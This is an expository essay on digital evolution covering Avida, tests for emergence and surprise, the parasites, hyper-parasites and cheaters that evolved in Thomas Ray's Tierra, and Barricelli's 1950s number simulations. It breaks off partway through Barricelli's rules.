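# Unanticipated strategies in evolved digital systems and the limits of predicting them

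## Digital evolution and what counts as an unanticipated strategy

Digital evolution is the study and use of evolution inside a computer. Researchers fill a simulated world with programs or designs that multiply with small random changes, and some leave more copies than others. Biologists run these experiments because the generations pass quickly. In *Avida*, a guide to the software platform of that name, Ofria and Wilke report that a population of 10,000 programs can go through 20,000 generations in a day on a desktop computer. Engineers use digital evolution to obtain designs that are hard to write by hand, such as a walking pattern for a robot. The first experiments date from the 1950s, and researchers have since repeatedly seen strategies evolve that nobody wrote. Some programs lived off the code of others, some cooperated, and some took advantage of that cooperation. Some designs scored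 well at a task without performing it. Whether anyone could have foreseen these strategies depends on how evolution runs in software and on what counts as foreseeing.

Evolution needs replication, variation and selection, but not DNA or any other particular material. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2020), Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe how a programmer supplies all three. For replication, the computer copies a data structure in memory called the genome, which is the sequence of instructions or numbers that makes up a digital organism or encodes a design. Variation comes from random changes to the copy. Selection is whatever makes some genomes leave more copies than others.

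Short programs can take over a digital population even when no line of code specifies that they should. Suppose a memory holds a thousand copies of a program sixty instructions long, and each program only copies itself, running one instruction per step of processor time. The memory is full, so every new copy overwrites a random older program. A copying error then produces a program that does the same job in forty instructions. In 120 steps, the long program copies itself twice and the short one three times. Each round of copying doubles a lineage, so without overwriting the long lineage would grow fourfold and the short one eightfold. Overwriting affects both equally, so the ratio of short to long programs doubles every 120 steps. If the mutant's lineage is not wiped out early by chance, the short programs equal the long ones in number after about ten doublings (2¹⁰ = 1,024), or 1,200 steps.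 After another 1,200 steps, they outnumber the long programs by roughly a thousand to one.

### Selection with and without a written score

In most engineering uses of digital evolution, the experimenter does express a preference, by writing a fitness function that scores candidates to determine which ones the system copies. Ofria and Wilke summarize the many variants as one procedure: create random candidate solutions, score each, keep a subset chosen largely by score, vary the survivors by random change or by recombining their parts, and repeat until some candidate is good enough. Lehman and colleagues suggest that the score for a legged robot might be the distance it walks before it falls. They compare this with a horse breeder who mates the fastest animals.

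In the example of the sixty-instruction program, no breeder selects the organisms. An organism's success is just the number of copies it leaves, which is called implicit fitness. The organisms compete for memory or processor time, and whatever helps a genome multiply spreads, whether or not anyone anticipated it.

The meaning of "unanticipated" depends on whether the experimenter writes a fitness function or leaves fitness implicit. With a written function, the experimenter has a purpose, and a candidate can score well while defeating it by exploiting a gap in the score itself or a fault in the simulator or the hardware. Under implicit fitness, the experimenter sets no task that an organism could cheat at. If an organism reproduces with the help of its neighbour's code, its strategy is unanticipated only in the sense that the experimenter did not expect it.

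### Avida

Avida, which Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created in 1993, combines the two. Each organism is a program, usually of 50 to 1,000 instructions drawn from a set of 26, and has its own simulated computer with a processor, a memory and a few places to store numbers. An instruction pointer tracks which instruction to execute next. It moves forward one place at a time unless an instruction sends it elsewhere, and returns to the start when it reaches the end of the program. To reproduce, an organism must first execute an instruction that reserves new memory, then repeat a copy instruction that copies one instruction at a time, and finally execute a divide instruction that splits off the offspring. The copy instruction sometimes writes a random instruction instead of the right one, with a probability that the experimenter sets. Any sequence of instructions is a legal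 program, so these errors never cause syntax faults, but they often result in an organism that cannot reproduce. The world has a fixed number of cells, and a newborn placed in an occupied cell kills the occupant. Organisms can also read in numbers, compute with them and output the results. If an output matches the result of a logic operation that the experimenter has chosen to reward, the organism's lineage gets more processor time and copies itself faster. The standard environment rewards nine such operations. The usual instruction set contains only one logic instruction, NAND ("not both"), but Fortuna, Zaman and colleagues point out in *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks* (2013) that organisms can build every other operation by combining NANDs.

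An experimenter writes the list of rewards, but no outside procedure ranks the organisms and picks the parents. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, a study run on Avida, makes the same distinction between the operations the investigator chooses to reward and the replication rates that follow from what each genome does in its environment. Avida checks only whether an output is correct, not how the organism arrived at it. Ofria and Wilke observe that organisms so compute their answers in a wide variety of ways, some surprising to a human reader.

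Two of Avida's rules block strategies that its designers anticipated. An organism's bonus takes effect only after the organism divides, partly because mutants that performed tasks but never reproduced could otherwise take up all the processor time and stop replication. In most experiments, a configuration setting also prevents organisms from reading or writing each other's genomes, which keeps out parasites like those that surprised people in Tierra, an earlier system.

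### Surprise as a test

Lehman and colleagues define surprise broadly, as observing an outcome that differs significantly from expectations, whether those expectations come from intuition, past experience or a theoretical model. They explicitly treat surprise as part of the experimenter's experience. They argue that a program can surprise even the person who wrote its unambiguous instructions, because for many programs no one can learn the outcome without running them. This claim rests on theorems about undecidability.

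An earlier attempt to make surprise do scientific work came from artificial life, the field that studies lifelike behaviour in artificial systems. Its researchers liked to call striking results "emergent", and critics complained that the word had become a substitute for explanation. In 1999 Ronald, Sipper and Capcarrère, in *Testing for Emergence in Artificial Life*, proposed a test that a result should pass before anyone gives it the label. They modelled it on Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence, which also relies on a human judge where a definition is lacking. The test has three clauses:

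1. Design. A designer has built the system by describing local interactions between its components in a language, L1.
2. Observation. An observer who knows the design fully describes the global behaviour of the running system in a language, L2.
3. Surprise. L1 and L2 are distinct, and the causal link between the interactions programmed in L1 and the behaviour seen in L2 is not obvious to the observer, who is therefore surprised.

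Under the second clause, the test counts only the surprise of a person who knows the rules and still did not expect the behaviour, because someone who has never seen the code will find almost anything surprising. Ronald and colleagues add that people are easily surprised, and that the important thing is how quickly the surprise fades once the observer tries to connect the two descriptions.

Langton's ant passes Ronald and colleagues' test of emergence. The ant moves over a grid of black and white cells. On a white cell it paints the cell black and turns right, and on a black cell it paints the cell white and turns left. L1, the language of design, consists of these two rules, which contain no term for a highway or a direction. Yet over tens of thousands of moves the ant builds a "highway", a repeating pattern of fixed width that extends in one direction for ever. A wall-following robot built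 by Luc Steels fails the test. Steels programmed it to seek walls and to avoid obstacles, and he called the resulting behaviour emergent because no part of the robot senses its distance from the wall as a category. Ronald and colleagues accept that the robot's design and its behaviour are described in different languages, but they think anyone who knows the two programmed behaviours can readily deduce that the robot will follow walls.

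Flocking is an awkward case for the test because the verdict depends on who is looking and when, as the test's three inventors concede. Simulated birds that follow three steering rules (avoid crowding, align with neighbours, stay close to them) will part around an obstacle and rejoin on the far side. In 1987 this was a clear instance of emergence. By 1999, the inventors judged, the same simulation arguably no longer passed, because computer-graphics artists used the technique every day. In each of their worked cases, the inventors are also the observers who report surprise or the lack of it. The test's third clause also covers two different reactions, marvelling at a result and failing to expect it. When simulated wasps build nests, the observer "marvels" at how sophisticated and lifelike the nests are. But an observer can marvel at a result they fully expected, and only the failed expectation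 matters for judging forecasts.

The distinction between the two languages still holds despite these complaints, and it fits evolved systems especially well. Ronald and Sipper (2001), in *Surprise versus unsurprise*, applied the test to robots with evolved behaviour and remarked that experimenters usually write the fitness function in L2 terms. The robot's L1 consists of sensor readings and motor commands, whereas the fitness score measures how well it avoids obstacles or gathers objects. An experimenter who evolves a controller therefore specifies the result but not how the sensors and motors should produce it. Under implicit fitness, the experimenter does not specify the result either.

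### Grades of surprise

Designers plan for some surprises. Ronald and Sipper's *Engineering, Emergent Engineering, and Artificial Life* (2000) sorts surprise into three grades, adapted from the known, the known unknown and the unknown unknown. "Unsurprise" is the absence of surprise, "unsurprising surprise" stays within well-defined bounds, and "surprising surprise" leaves the observer completely taken aback.

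They illustrate unsurprise with an engineer designing a motel for a national chain. The client specifies the number of rooms, standard units, plot and budget in L2. The engineer translates these requirements into L1 as a layout of wings, corridors and ducts, then calculates the cost and adjusts the plan. If the chain wants a few more rooms, the engineer can lengthen a wing. Established theory connects the two languages at every step, and any surprise is a fault that the engineer tries to eliminate.

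The same engineer then builds a scanner for the entrance of city hall, to recognise the faces of known troublemakers. It uses a neural network, a program that sets its internal weights during training on examples. The scanner recognises 98.5% of faces in the laboratory but only 2.3% on its first day at city hall. The engineer traces the failure to a change in the lighting, which explains it in L2. There is no explanation in L1, the language of neurons and weights, and the only remedy is to retrain the network on the spot. The scanner can produce both kinds of surprise, depending on what the engineer is prepared for. Ronald and Sipper use it to illustrate unsurprising surprise, because the engineer cannot say why the network works, yet expects it to work and plans accordingly. This applies to the laboratory result. The failure at city hall fits their closing remarks, which list a network's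 poor performance and a falling bridge among the nasty, surprising surprises.

In artificial life, the grade of surprise depends on what the researcher was trying to do. Someone who uses a simulation to confirm a theory hopes for no surprise. Someone who runs an evolutionary experiment on flocking without specifying the behaviour exactly wants to learn something new about flocks, and so hopes for surprise within bounds. A bewildering result that may not be flocking at all is outside those bounds. The grades are useful only if somebody set the bounds beforehand, because otherwise a researcher can always decide afterwards that a result was the sort of surprise one should have expected.

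### Writing the expectation down

The theorist Peter Cariani had already defined emergence as the deviation of a physical system's behaviour from an observer's model of it. On this definition, Soler-Adillon explains in *The Open, the Closed and the Emergent*, the observer defines the system's states and the transitions between them, then uses that model to predict what the system will do, and counts as emergent any behaviour the model did not predict. Two observers with different models can therefore disagree about the same run without either being mistaken. Abrahão and Zenil (2021), in *Emergence and Algorithmic Information Dynamics of Systems and Observers*, list this among the challenges of defining emergence, since a phenomenon that looks emergent to one observer may look reducible to another because of what the second already knows. This dependence on the observer is tolerable in a history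 of failed forecasts, provided the observer's model is known. Ronald and colleagues concluded that anyone who accepts Cariani's view would want to document expectations before diagnosing emergence.

Most of what the field of digital evolution knows about its own surprises comes from recollection. Lehman and colleagues explain that unexpected results often look like nuisances, so the researcher fixes the bug or changes the experiment and moves on. Surprise is also subjective and fits poorly in a scientific paper, so the stories circulated by word of mouth, at conferences and as comic relief in talks. To collect them, the organisers sent a call to the field's mailing lists and selected 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions for a "greatest hits" collection. The accounts are first-hand and the organisers had them checked, so they are good evidence that such surprises happen and of how they happen,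 but poor evidence of how often, because nobody counted the experiments that went as planned. They also cannot show exactly what an experimenter believed before the run, and years of retelling may have made some results sound more surprising than they were.

Readers are prone to the opposite error because of hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable an event was once it has happened. Most of the anecdotes come with an explanation, which can make the outcome look like something any competent person would have predicted. Lehman and colleagues ask readers to allow for this, and argue that experimenters are generally well placed to report their own surprise. Experimenters are better placed than readers who already know the outcome, but readers cannot tell from a report made afterwards, however honest, which part of the outcome the experimenter had failed to anticipate.

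### Kind, mechanism and course

Suppose an engineer evolves controllers for the lift in a simulated office tower. Her fitness function rewards a shorter average waiting time among the passengers who board, and she plans twenty runs of a thousand generations. Before starting, she could make forecasts at three levels.

She could forecast the kind of strategy that will appear, for example that in at least one run a controller will lower the average without getting anyone to their floor sooner. She has reason to expect this because her score leaves out people who never board. She could go further and forecast the mechanism. Perhaps the lift will stop serving the top floors, where calls take the most time, and the people stranded there will never enter the average. Or she could forecast the course of events, meaning when the strategy will appear and in which run, such as before generation 300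 in run seven.

Suppose that in four of the twenty runs the winning controller opens the doors for an instant at every floor it passes, and that a bug makes the simulator record everyone waiting there as having boarded. The engineer predicted the kind of strategy correctly but got the mechanism wrong, because she had studied the gap in her score and overlooked the fault in her simulator. She could only guess at the course of the runs. In Ronald and Sipper's terms, this is an unsurprising surprise for her and a surprising surprise for a colleague who had expected all twenty controllers to run the lifts well.

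A forecast can be right at one level and wrong at another. The engineer didn't know which run would go wrong, but that was no reason to doubt that some run would. A forecast of kind is easy to make safe by making it vague. "Something odd will happen" fits any outcome, whereas her forecast would have failed if all twenty lifts had learned to carry people promptly. Hindsight is most misleading at the level of mechanism. Once someone has pointed out the line of code that counts an open door as a boarding, the mistake looks obvious, and people can easily believe, wrongly, that a forecast of "some exploit" had included it all along.

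## How parasites, their enemies and cheaters arose in Tierra

Tierra, which the ecologist Thomas Ray first ran on 3 January 1990, is the classic case of digital organisms evolving strategies that nobody programmed. Some programs evolved to reproduce using other programs' code, and others then evolved to make these parasites copy the wrong genome. Programs that could reproduce only in groups evolved later, as did cheaters that exploited the groups. Ray published every instruction of the founding program and left several accounts of what he had expected from it, so readers can trace many of the strategies to particular instructions and compare them with his forecasts.

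In *How I created life in a virtual universe*, Ray (1993) traces the idea for Tierra to a chance meeting with a member of MIT's Artificial Intelligence Lab, who remarked that a computer program can copy itself. Ray, who was studying tropical vines in Costa Rica, thought at once that self-copying with errors ought to produce evolution, but he knew too little about computers to try it for another ten years. In October 1989 he took his plan to a group of artificial-life researchers in New Mexico. Most were sceptical and told him that machine code is "brittle", meaning that a random change to a working program almost always breaks it. The exception was Steen Rasmussen, who was already mutating programs in a computer's memory, although Fortuna and colleagues note that this produced many unstable organisms.

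Ray did adopt one suggestion. Levy (1992) reports in *Artificial life*, a journalist's account of the field, that Chris Langton and Doyne Farmer advised him to run his organisms on an imaginary computer simulated inside a real one. If an organism escaped, no other machine could run its code. The imaginary computer also let Ray design a machine language that could withstand mutation.

### A machine language that survives mutation

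Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, describes how Tierra's language differs from ordinary machine code. Ordinary instructions carry numbers, such as the memory address to jump to, and each different number in effect makes a different instruction. Ray calculated that some versions of Redcode, the language of the programming game Core War, have ten instructions in name but about 10¹¹ in effect. Tierra's language has 32 instructions and none of them carries a number, so each fits into five bits and every five-bit pattern is a legal instruction. A program that needs a number builds it in a register, a processor slot that holds a single value.

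The other departure is how a program refers to a place in memory. Ray took his solution from molecules, which find one another by complementary shape. Two of the 32 instructions, written here as 0 and 1, do nothing when executed and serve as labels, which Ray called templates. A jump followed by 0001 makes the system search memory in both directions for the nearest 1110 and continue execution there. If it finds no match within a set distance, generally 200 to 400 instructions, the jump fails and counts as an error. The search ignores the boundaries between programs.

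In most runs the memory had room for about 60,000 instructions. Each organism owned the block it was born in and could reserve a second for its offspring. Only the owner could write in these blocks, but any organism could read them and execute their code. Ray likened this protection to a semi-permeable membrane. He wanted it because programs in earlier systems such as Core War destroyed one another on contact.

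Tierra uses two queues, one to share out processor time and one to decide which organisms die. The "slicer" gives each organism's processor a short turn in rotation. The experimenter decides how the length of a turn depends on the organism's size. Constant turns favour short organisms, while turns proportional to size favour no particular size. Once memory is about 80% full, the "reaper" kills the organism at the head of its queue. New organisms join at the back. An organism generally moves one place towards the head when it makes an error, and one place back when it successfully executes either of two error-prone instructions, so badly flawed programs die early. The reaper frees a dead organism's memory but does not erase its code.

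Ray added three sources of error. Background mutation flips about one bit in memory for every 10,000 instructions executed. Copying flips about one bit for every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, so roughly one in every 12 to 31 copies of an 80-instruction program contains an error. Instructions also occasionally execute incorrectly, so that an instruction to add one adds two or nothing.

The system needed a first organism. Ray had written one, 80 instructions long, to debug the simulator, and had given it no ability except to copy itself. This "ancestor" works as follows:

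1. It searches backwards for the label 1111, which marks its start, and forwards for 1110, which marks its end.
2. It subtracts one address from the other to get its length, and keeps its location and length in its registers.
3. It reserves a block of that length for an offspring.
4. It calls its copy routine, which has the label 1100 and copies one instruction at a time until a countdown from the length reaches zero.
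5. It divides, which gives the offspring a processor of its own, and returns to step 3.

The first copy takes 839 steps, and each later one takes 813. After about 400,000 steps, roughly 375 organisms and their unfinished offspring have filled the memory to the threshold, and the reaper begins removing organisms.

### One flipped bit

The label of the ancestor's copy routine occupies positions 40 to 43, counting from zero. If a mutation flips the lowest bit of instruction 42, the label changes from 1100 to 1110, which marks the end of the program. When the mutant measures itself, its forward search stops at this false end. It counts one more instruction, because a spacer normally follows the end label, so it measures its length as 45. It therefore reserves memory for 45 instructions and copies only instructions 0 to 44. Ray named the offspring 0045aaa, after its length and its order of appearance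 among organisms of that length. This offspring can measure itself, reserve memory and divide, but it has no copy routine.

One can work out from the printed code why this accident lasts. The offspring also has the false end label near its end, so it too measures itself as 45 instructions long and passes on the same genome. The flipped bit also removed the mutant's only 1100 label. The mutant still has a copy routine, but its call can no longer find that routine, so even the birth of the first short offspring depends on a neighbour's code.

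0045aaa cannot reproduce on its own. If an ancestor is within the search distance, the parasite's call for 1100 finds the ancestor's label, and the parasite's instruction pointer moves into the ancestor's copy routine. The parasite's processor runs the routine, and its registers hold the parasite's location and length, so the routine copies the parasite. When the routine finishes, the pointer returns to the point of the call in the parasite's code, and the parasite divides. The host's processor continues undisturbed, and the host is worse off only because it now has a faster competitor. The ancestor takes ten steps to copy each instruction, so a genome 35 instructions shorter saves about 350 of the 813 steps. In Ray's runs, such parasites typically began to appear within the first few million steps.

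Fortuna and colleagues observe that the only selective pressure in Tierra was for rapid self-replication, which shortened genomes. Parasites' genomes could shrink further than those of independent organisms because a parasite can drop any code that its neighbours reliably provide.

Levy describes how Ray followed the first run on a bar chart. Programs of 79 instructions overtook the ancestor, slightly shorter ones followed, and then a bar for organisms of only 45 instructions began to grow. Ray thought a program needed at least sixty-odd instructions to copy itself, so he inferred that the 45-instruction organisms were getting help. They were, but his minimum was too high. Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* that evolution later produced an organism of 22 instructions that copied itself unaided, in 146 steps instead of the ancestor's 839.

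### Defence and counter-defence

In freely evolving runs, organisms of 79 instructions sometimes dominated for long periods, and parasites kept appearing but failed to spread. To test whether the hosts were responsible, Ray placed one parasite of type 0045aaa between two hosts of type 0079aab. The parasite reproduced a little and then died out. When he repeated the experiment with the ancestor as host, parasite and host coexisted indefinitely.

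Ray's papers do not explain how the immunity worked. According to Levy, immune hosts stopped keeping their location and size in the registers, so a parasite that used their code lost track of its own location and size, while the hosts had to measure themselves again each time. He adds that this made the hosts longer and slower. The explanation fits badly with Ray's evidence, because the immune hosts that Ray tested were one instruction shorter than the ancestor. Ray found repeated self-measurement in the code of the hyper-parasites, which appeared later, and Levy may have confused them with the immune hosts.

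Parasites of 51 instructions occasionally invaded populations of immune hosts. When Ray tested one of them, 0051aao, against the immune host 0079aab, the two coexisted. The parasite was a direct descendant of 0045aaa in which seven instructions of unknown origin had replaced instruction 39. Fourteen other genotypes of the same length all failed against the same host, so length alone did not explain its success. Ray inferred that 0051aao had some way round the immunity, but he did not identify it.

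Ray worked out how the hyper-parasites operated. His example, 0080gai, is as long as the ancestor and differs from it in 19 instructions. Two of the changes let it take over a parasite's processor. When its copy routine finishes, it jumps to the organism's own reproduction loop instead of returning to the caller, so a visiting parasite's instruction pointer stays in the host's code. The organism also measures itself again after every copy, which writes its own location and length into the registers of whichever processor is executing the code. If that processor belongs to a parasite, the parasite copies itself once and then uses its processor time to copy the host.

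Levy describes the hyper-parasites as constantly checking for parasites and attacking any they found. The mechanism in Ray's paper requires no detection. The organism measures itself after every copy, whether or not a parasite is present, and the same few instructions it uses to reproduce also capture a visiting parasite. Levy's description makes the strategy sound more elaborate, and so harder to foresee, than it was.

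### Groups and cheaters

The hyper-parasites drove the parasites to extinction, which left a population of close relatives. Ray regarded this relatedness as the condition for cooperation, as biologists do when they explain the colonies of ants and bees by kinship. Organisms of 61 instructions soon took over. After making a copy, Ray's example, 0061acg, must return to its own start to measure itself, but the label it jumps to is at the end of its genome. If a similar organism lies immediately before it in memory, the jump lands at the end of that neighbour's genome, and execution continues into the start of 0061acg. Without such a neighbour, the copying fails.

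These programs worked only beside their own kind. Ray suggests that they spread despite this apparent disadvantage because relying on neighbours allowed shorter code. They were 24% shorter than the ancestor, partly because their labels had shrunk from four instructions to three. Three binary digits give only eight labels instead of sixteen, but jumping into a neighbour's tail let some labels serve two purposes. The neighbour loses no processor time, since the organism that jumped uses its own processor.

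Cheaters then invaded the groups. Ray's example, 0027aab, has only 27 instructions and sits between two group members, where it intercepts the instruction pointer passing between them. It writes its own location and length into the registers, then sends the pointer to the next group member, past the self-measurement code that would have corrected those values. The group member's processor therefore copies the cheater. Hyper-parasites had defeated parasites in the same way, by overwriting the registers of a processor passing through their code.

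The sequence from ancestor to cheater took about a billion steps. Levy quotes Ray as saying that when the parasites died out, at around 550 million steps, he thought he would never see them again because the defence "seemed ironclad". He thought this even though he had already watched one successful defence fail. He was right that the existing parasites could not get past the hyper-parasites. But once those parasites were gone, selection favoured different traits, and the group members that evolved were vulnerable to a new kind of parasite.

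### Shortcuts in measuring and copying

Some strategies did not involve neighbours. In one run, organisms that had lost the label marking their end calculated their length by doubling the distance from their start to a label in the middle of the genome.

Ray let another run continue for 15 billion steps and examined an organism from the end of it. The ancestor's copy loop used part of each pass to check whether it had finished and jump back to the top. The evolved loop copied three instructions in each pass, so it checked and jumped less often and needed six steps per instruction instead of ten. Programmers call this "unrolling the loop".

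The same organism also obtained extra processor time. Ray had made each turn proportional to the size of the organism's memory block, so that neither long nor short programs would have an advantage. The organism's code was 36 instructions long, but it doubled its measured length before reserving memory for its offspring. Each offspring therefore occupied a block of 72 and received twice the processor time due to a program of its length. The copy loop counted down by two for each instruction, so copying still stopped in the right place. Ray's setting is neutral only if each block is as long as the program inside it, and no rule enforced that. Ray had set no task, but he had intended the setting to be neutral, and the organism's way around that intention resembles the exploits that engineers find in their scoring functions.

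### Experiments with mutation switched off

To study ecology separately from evolution, Ray put saved organisms into a fresh memory and set the mutation rates to zero. In a memory that favours short programs, the parasite 0045aaa has an advantage over the ancestor, but only while ancestors are common. When ancestors become scarce, most parasites are too far from any copy routine to find one. Their calls fail, the errors move them towards the head of the reaper's queue, and they die. The ancestors then recover, followed by the parasites. The Lotka–Volterra equations describe such oscillations in predators and their prey.

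Hosts also competed with one another. Organisms of 79 instructions coexisted with those of 80 or 81, but eliminated those of 93 after about six million steps. Ray then ran a community of 20 host sizes for 30 million steps, after which only the eight smallest sizes remained. When he repeated the run with one parasite genotype, 0045aaa, added to the same starting community, 15 host sizes survived, along with the parasite's own size. Ray compared the parasite to a keystone predator, which limits the strongest competitor and so lets weaker ones survive. His papers describe only one such comparison, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its magnitude.

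Because Ray had switched off mutation, his experiment could show a parasite preserving diversity but not creating it. Zaman, Devangam and Ofria later studied digital hosts and parasites that could evolve, and concluded in *Rapid Host-Parasite Coevolution Drives the Production and Maintenance of Diversity* that coevolution both creates and preserves diversity.

Switching off mutation did not always stop evolution in Tierra. When Ray set the mutation rate to zero to halt evolution in one run, the organisms kept changing. Some offspring resembled neither parent because they combined pieces of code from different organisms, which Ray called sex. He had not worked out the mechanism, but he attributed it to parasites, which copy sloppily and probably cannot distinguish living code from half-finished offspring or from the dead code that the reaper leaves behind. In his ecological experiments, he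 had to impose a separate rule that organisms must breed true. This is one of the better-documented surprises in Tierra because Ray had acted on his expectation that evolution would stop without mutation.

Ray created one of the relationships in the 1991 paper by hand, splitting the ancestor into two organisms of 46 and 64 instructions that each lacked part of the code for copying. Neither could reproduce alone, but together they formed a stable partnership. Ray did not know whether such a pair had ever arisen spontaneously. The experiment shows that this kind of partnership is possible under Tierra's rules, but not that it evolves there.

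### What Ray expected

Ray's surviving accounts of his expectations date from after the first run. They agree that he regarded the virtual computer and the ancestor as a starting point, and planned to spend years modifying the computer and writing better versions of the ancestor. But "I never had to write another creature," he told Levy. Slack's 1994 profile, *Virtual Evolution*, quotes his summary: "It fulfilled my dreams, not my expectations."

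The accounts differ on other points. Levy quotes Ray as saying he believed the warning about brittle code. In his own essay, published a year later, Ray wrote that he had not entirely accepted it, because the same argument would apply to DNA, where random changes also usually do harm. Lehman and colleagues also compress the timeline when they write that Tierra produced complex ecologies the first time it ran without crashing. Parasites did appear on the first night. But Ray's laptop executed about 12 million steps an hour, so it would have needed nearly two days to reach 550 million steps, when the parasites died out, and about three and a half days for the billion steps that led to the cheaters.

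Ray's clearest error was expecting to wait years for interesting evolution, which appeared in less than a day. He was better prepared for the kind of strategy that would appear than his surprise suggests. He was an ecologist who studied relations between species, and he had designed a language in which programs search beyond their own boundaries and a memory in which they can execute whatever they find there. In the 1991 paper he wrote that the operating system and the instruction set determine which relationships between individuals are possible, and he named predator and prey, parasite and host, and mutual benefit. He also wrote there that freely evolving organisms would find ways of exploiting one another that people "would never think of". But the parasites had already appeared by then, so neither passage counts as a forecast. Ray also looked for earlier experiments like his and found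 none, missing Nils Barricelli's report of parasites among self-copying numbers in the 1950s.

Ray's accounts give no sign that he foresaw the mechanism. He had written the ancestor to test the simulator and had not thought about what it might turn into. Yet the ancestor was prone to this kind of accident because it uses twelve of the sixteen possible four-digit labels. If a mutation changes one digit of a label, three times out of four the result is another label that the program already uses. Someone who had counted the labels could have predicted that organisms would confuse them. To predict the parasite, they would also have had to notice that one particular confusion cuts off the copy routine and leaves everything else intact, and that a neighbour's routine can take its place. Flipping each of the ancestor's 400 bits in turn would have revealed the mutant only if each result was tested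 alongside other organisms.

Ray's training influenced his descriptions as well as his design. He warned that biologists will view digital organisms in the terms they know from organic life: "what we see is what we know". *Fundamental constraints to the logic of living systems*, a review, notes that the same classes of interaction recur in digital and natural systems, and takes this as a sign that only a limited set is possible. The parasites support this reading well, since the code clearly shows that they depend on a host. "Social" and "cheater" are looser analogies, and a programmer might have described the same organisms in terms of shared labels and overwritten registers.

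### Why the runs stalled

The first night's results exceeded Ray's expectations and encouraged him to make a bolder forecast. Every organism that adapts to its neighbours changes the conditions to which those neighbours must adapt. Ray argued that diversity and complexity could therefore drive their own growth, and he hoped eventually for a digital counterpart of the Cambrian explosion, the sudden diversification of animal life that he dated to about 600 million years ago. It did not happen. Taylor (2014), citing Ray, reports in *Evolution in Virtual Worlds* that each run eventually reached a state in which the only new variants were neutral, meaning that they reproduced no better and no worse than those already there.

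When selection favoured short programs, the genomes in each run shrank to a minimum length and stayed there. That minimum was 22 instructions in one run, and 27 and 30 in others. Ray attributed the longer minimums to local optima, which are designs that no small change can improve even though a better design exists.

In runs with a neutral slicer, organisms of eighty-odd instructions dominated for between 178 million and 1.44 billion steps, then gave way within one or two million steps to organisms of 400 to 800 instructions. Those communities alternated between long calm periods and chaotic ones, but Ray did not see the organisms' sizes settle into a substantially larger or smaller range. Two of the communities died out. Their genomes had grown about tenfold while the mutation rate had stayed the same, so probably few copies were accurate. *Models of Extinction*, a review, describes Tierra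 runs from 1995 in which Christoph Adami, one of Avida's creators, recorded how long each "species" lasted. The lifetimes roughly followed a power law, with many short ones and a few very long ones, so an observer could not have named a typical age at which a dominant form would disappear.

Adami's later work suggests why the novelty ran out. He measures an organism's complexity by how much information its genome holds about its environment. According to *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics* (2007), this complexity rises for some time as organisms evolve in a single niche, then levels off at the maximum the niche offers. The result concerns Avida, but it applies naturally to Tierra, where the physical environment consists of uniform memory and regular turns of processor time. Once a genome has adapted to these, it has little left to adapt to. *Cascade of Complexity* also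 cites the researcher Russell Standish for the view that Tierra's environment was not rich enough.

Ray's argument about neighbours is an objection to this account, because other organisms are part of the environment and they keep changing. Organisms in Tierra do create new conditions for one another, but Taylor explains why these are of only a few sorts. Apart from competing for space and time, organisms affect one another almost entirely through the open code that made parasites possible. An organism can find a place in a neighbour's code and read or execute what is there. These abilities are enough for parasitism and the defences against it, but not for many other conceivable interactions, and no mutation can add the abilities those would need, because the experimenter fixed the processor and the language.

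If a poor environment caused the stall, a richer one should postpone it. Avida's designers enriched its environment by rewarding organisms for computation. Adami called this the most important difference from Tierra in an interview with O'Neill (2003), published in *Digital Evolution*. Avida's organisms evolved complex functions as a result, but Taylor points out that the experimenters had built in the drive towards complexity by rewarding nine tasks of increasing difficulty. Avida's success supports the idea that a poor environment caused the stall, but it doesn't show that organisms can sustain such a drive among themselves.

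Ray also tried to enrich the environment with a version called Network Tierra. Slack reports that he estimated a single computer able to hold a sufficiently complex world would cost 300 million dollars, and planned instead to use the spare time of thousands of machines on the Internet. The organisms would migrate between machines in search of processor time. *Perspectives for Strong Artificial Life* describes his analogy with the Amazon, where he thought diversity depended more on the many interactions between species than on the physical setting.

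Ray also changed the organisms. In 1994 he and Kurt Thearling had begun to let a digital organism run its program at several points at once, each with its own instruction pointer, or thread. *Evolution of differentiated expression patterns in digital organisms* reports that evolution increased the number of threads to the maximum allowed. In Network Tierra the threads could perform different operations, like the specialised cells of an animal, and an organism could look for another machine to place its offspring on.

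In *Interview with Tom Ray* (2006), Ray told a hobbyist who writes as Second Part To Hell that the founding organisms had two types of cell and that he had wanted to see the number of types increase. He did not mention any increase. He also said that the experiment had not been about scale, although in 1994 he had put size first among the network's attractions. He had never organised a mass public version because he was not convinced that even a really large network would produce a digital Cambrian explosion. He said that open-ended evolution remained a challenge for the field and that he did not know the prospects of overcoming it.

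## Self-copying and parasitism in systems without a designed ancestor

Ray wrote Tierra's ancestor by hand, and the first parasite arose from it through a single flipped bit. The parasite might therefore have depended on quirks of that program, such as its crowded set of labels. Experiments that start from random numbers or random instructions can test this, because nobody designs the first thing that copies itself. The oldest such experiment predates Tierra by 37 years.

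### Barricelli's numbers

According to the Institute for Advanced Study's biography *Nils A. Barricelli*, John von Neumann invited Barricelli to Princeton in 1953, where he simulated evolution on the Institute's new computer. Barricelli, an Italian-Norwegian scientist, published the results in an Italian journal in 1954. Taylor and Bianchi (2026), in *A Commentary on Nils Aall Barricelli's "Esempi Numerici di Processi di Evoluzione"*, call this paper the first publication on computational evolution that they know of. They think it would have shaped the field of artificial life had it been better known in the 1980s. Copies are scarce, and Taylor (2025), in *News archive*, describes rewriting the simulation in a modern programming language to regenerate the figures. Taylor and Bianchi published their English translation in October 2026.

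Barricelli's translated paper *Numerical Examples of Evolutionary Processes* (2026) starts from the idea that survival of the fittest is a statistical process and should therefore apply to anything that reproduces and mutates, including numbers. But Barricelli did not believe that reproduction, mutation and selection could by themselves start an evolution like that of living things. In *Numerical Testing of Evolution Theories* (1962), he wrote that numbers that merely copy themselves and change "will never become anything more complex than plain numbers". He thought symbiosis was also needed, and had argued since 1947 that genes descend from independent organisms that joined together. He therefore wrote rules under which no number can multiply alone.

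The numbers stand in a row of squares, some of them empty, and the rules produce the next row:

1. A number *n* moves *n* squares, to the right if it is positive and to the left if it is negative.
2. If the square directly above its new place holds a different number *m*, a second copy of *n* goes *m* squares from *n*'s old place. If that copy also lands under a different number, the same rule produces another.
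3. If two different numbers arrive in one square, the square stays empty. If two equal numbers arrive, one remains.

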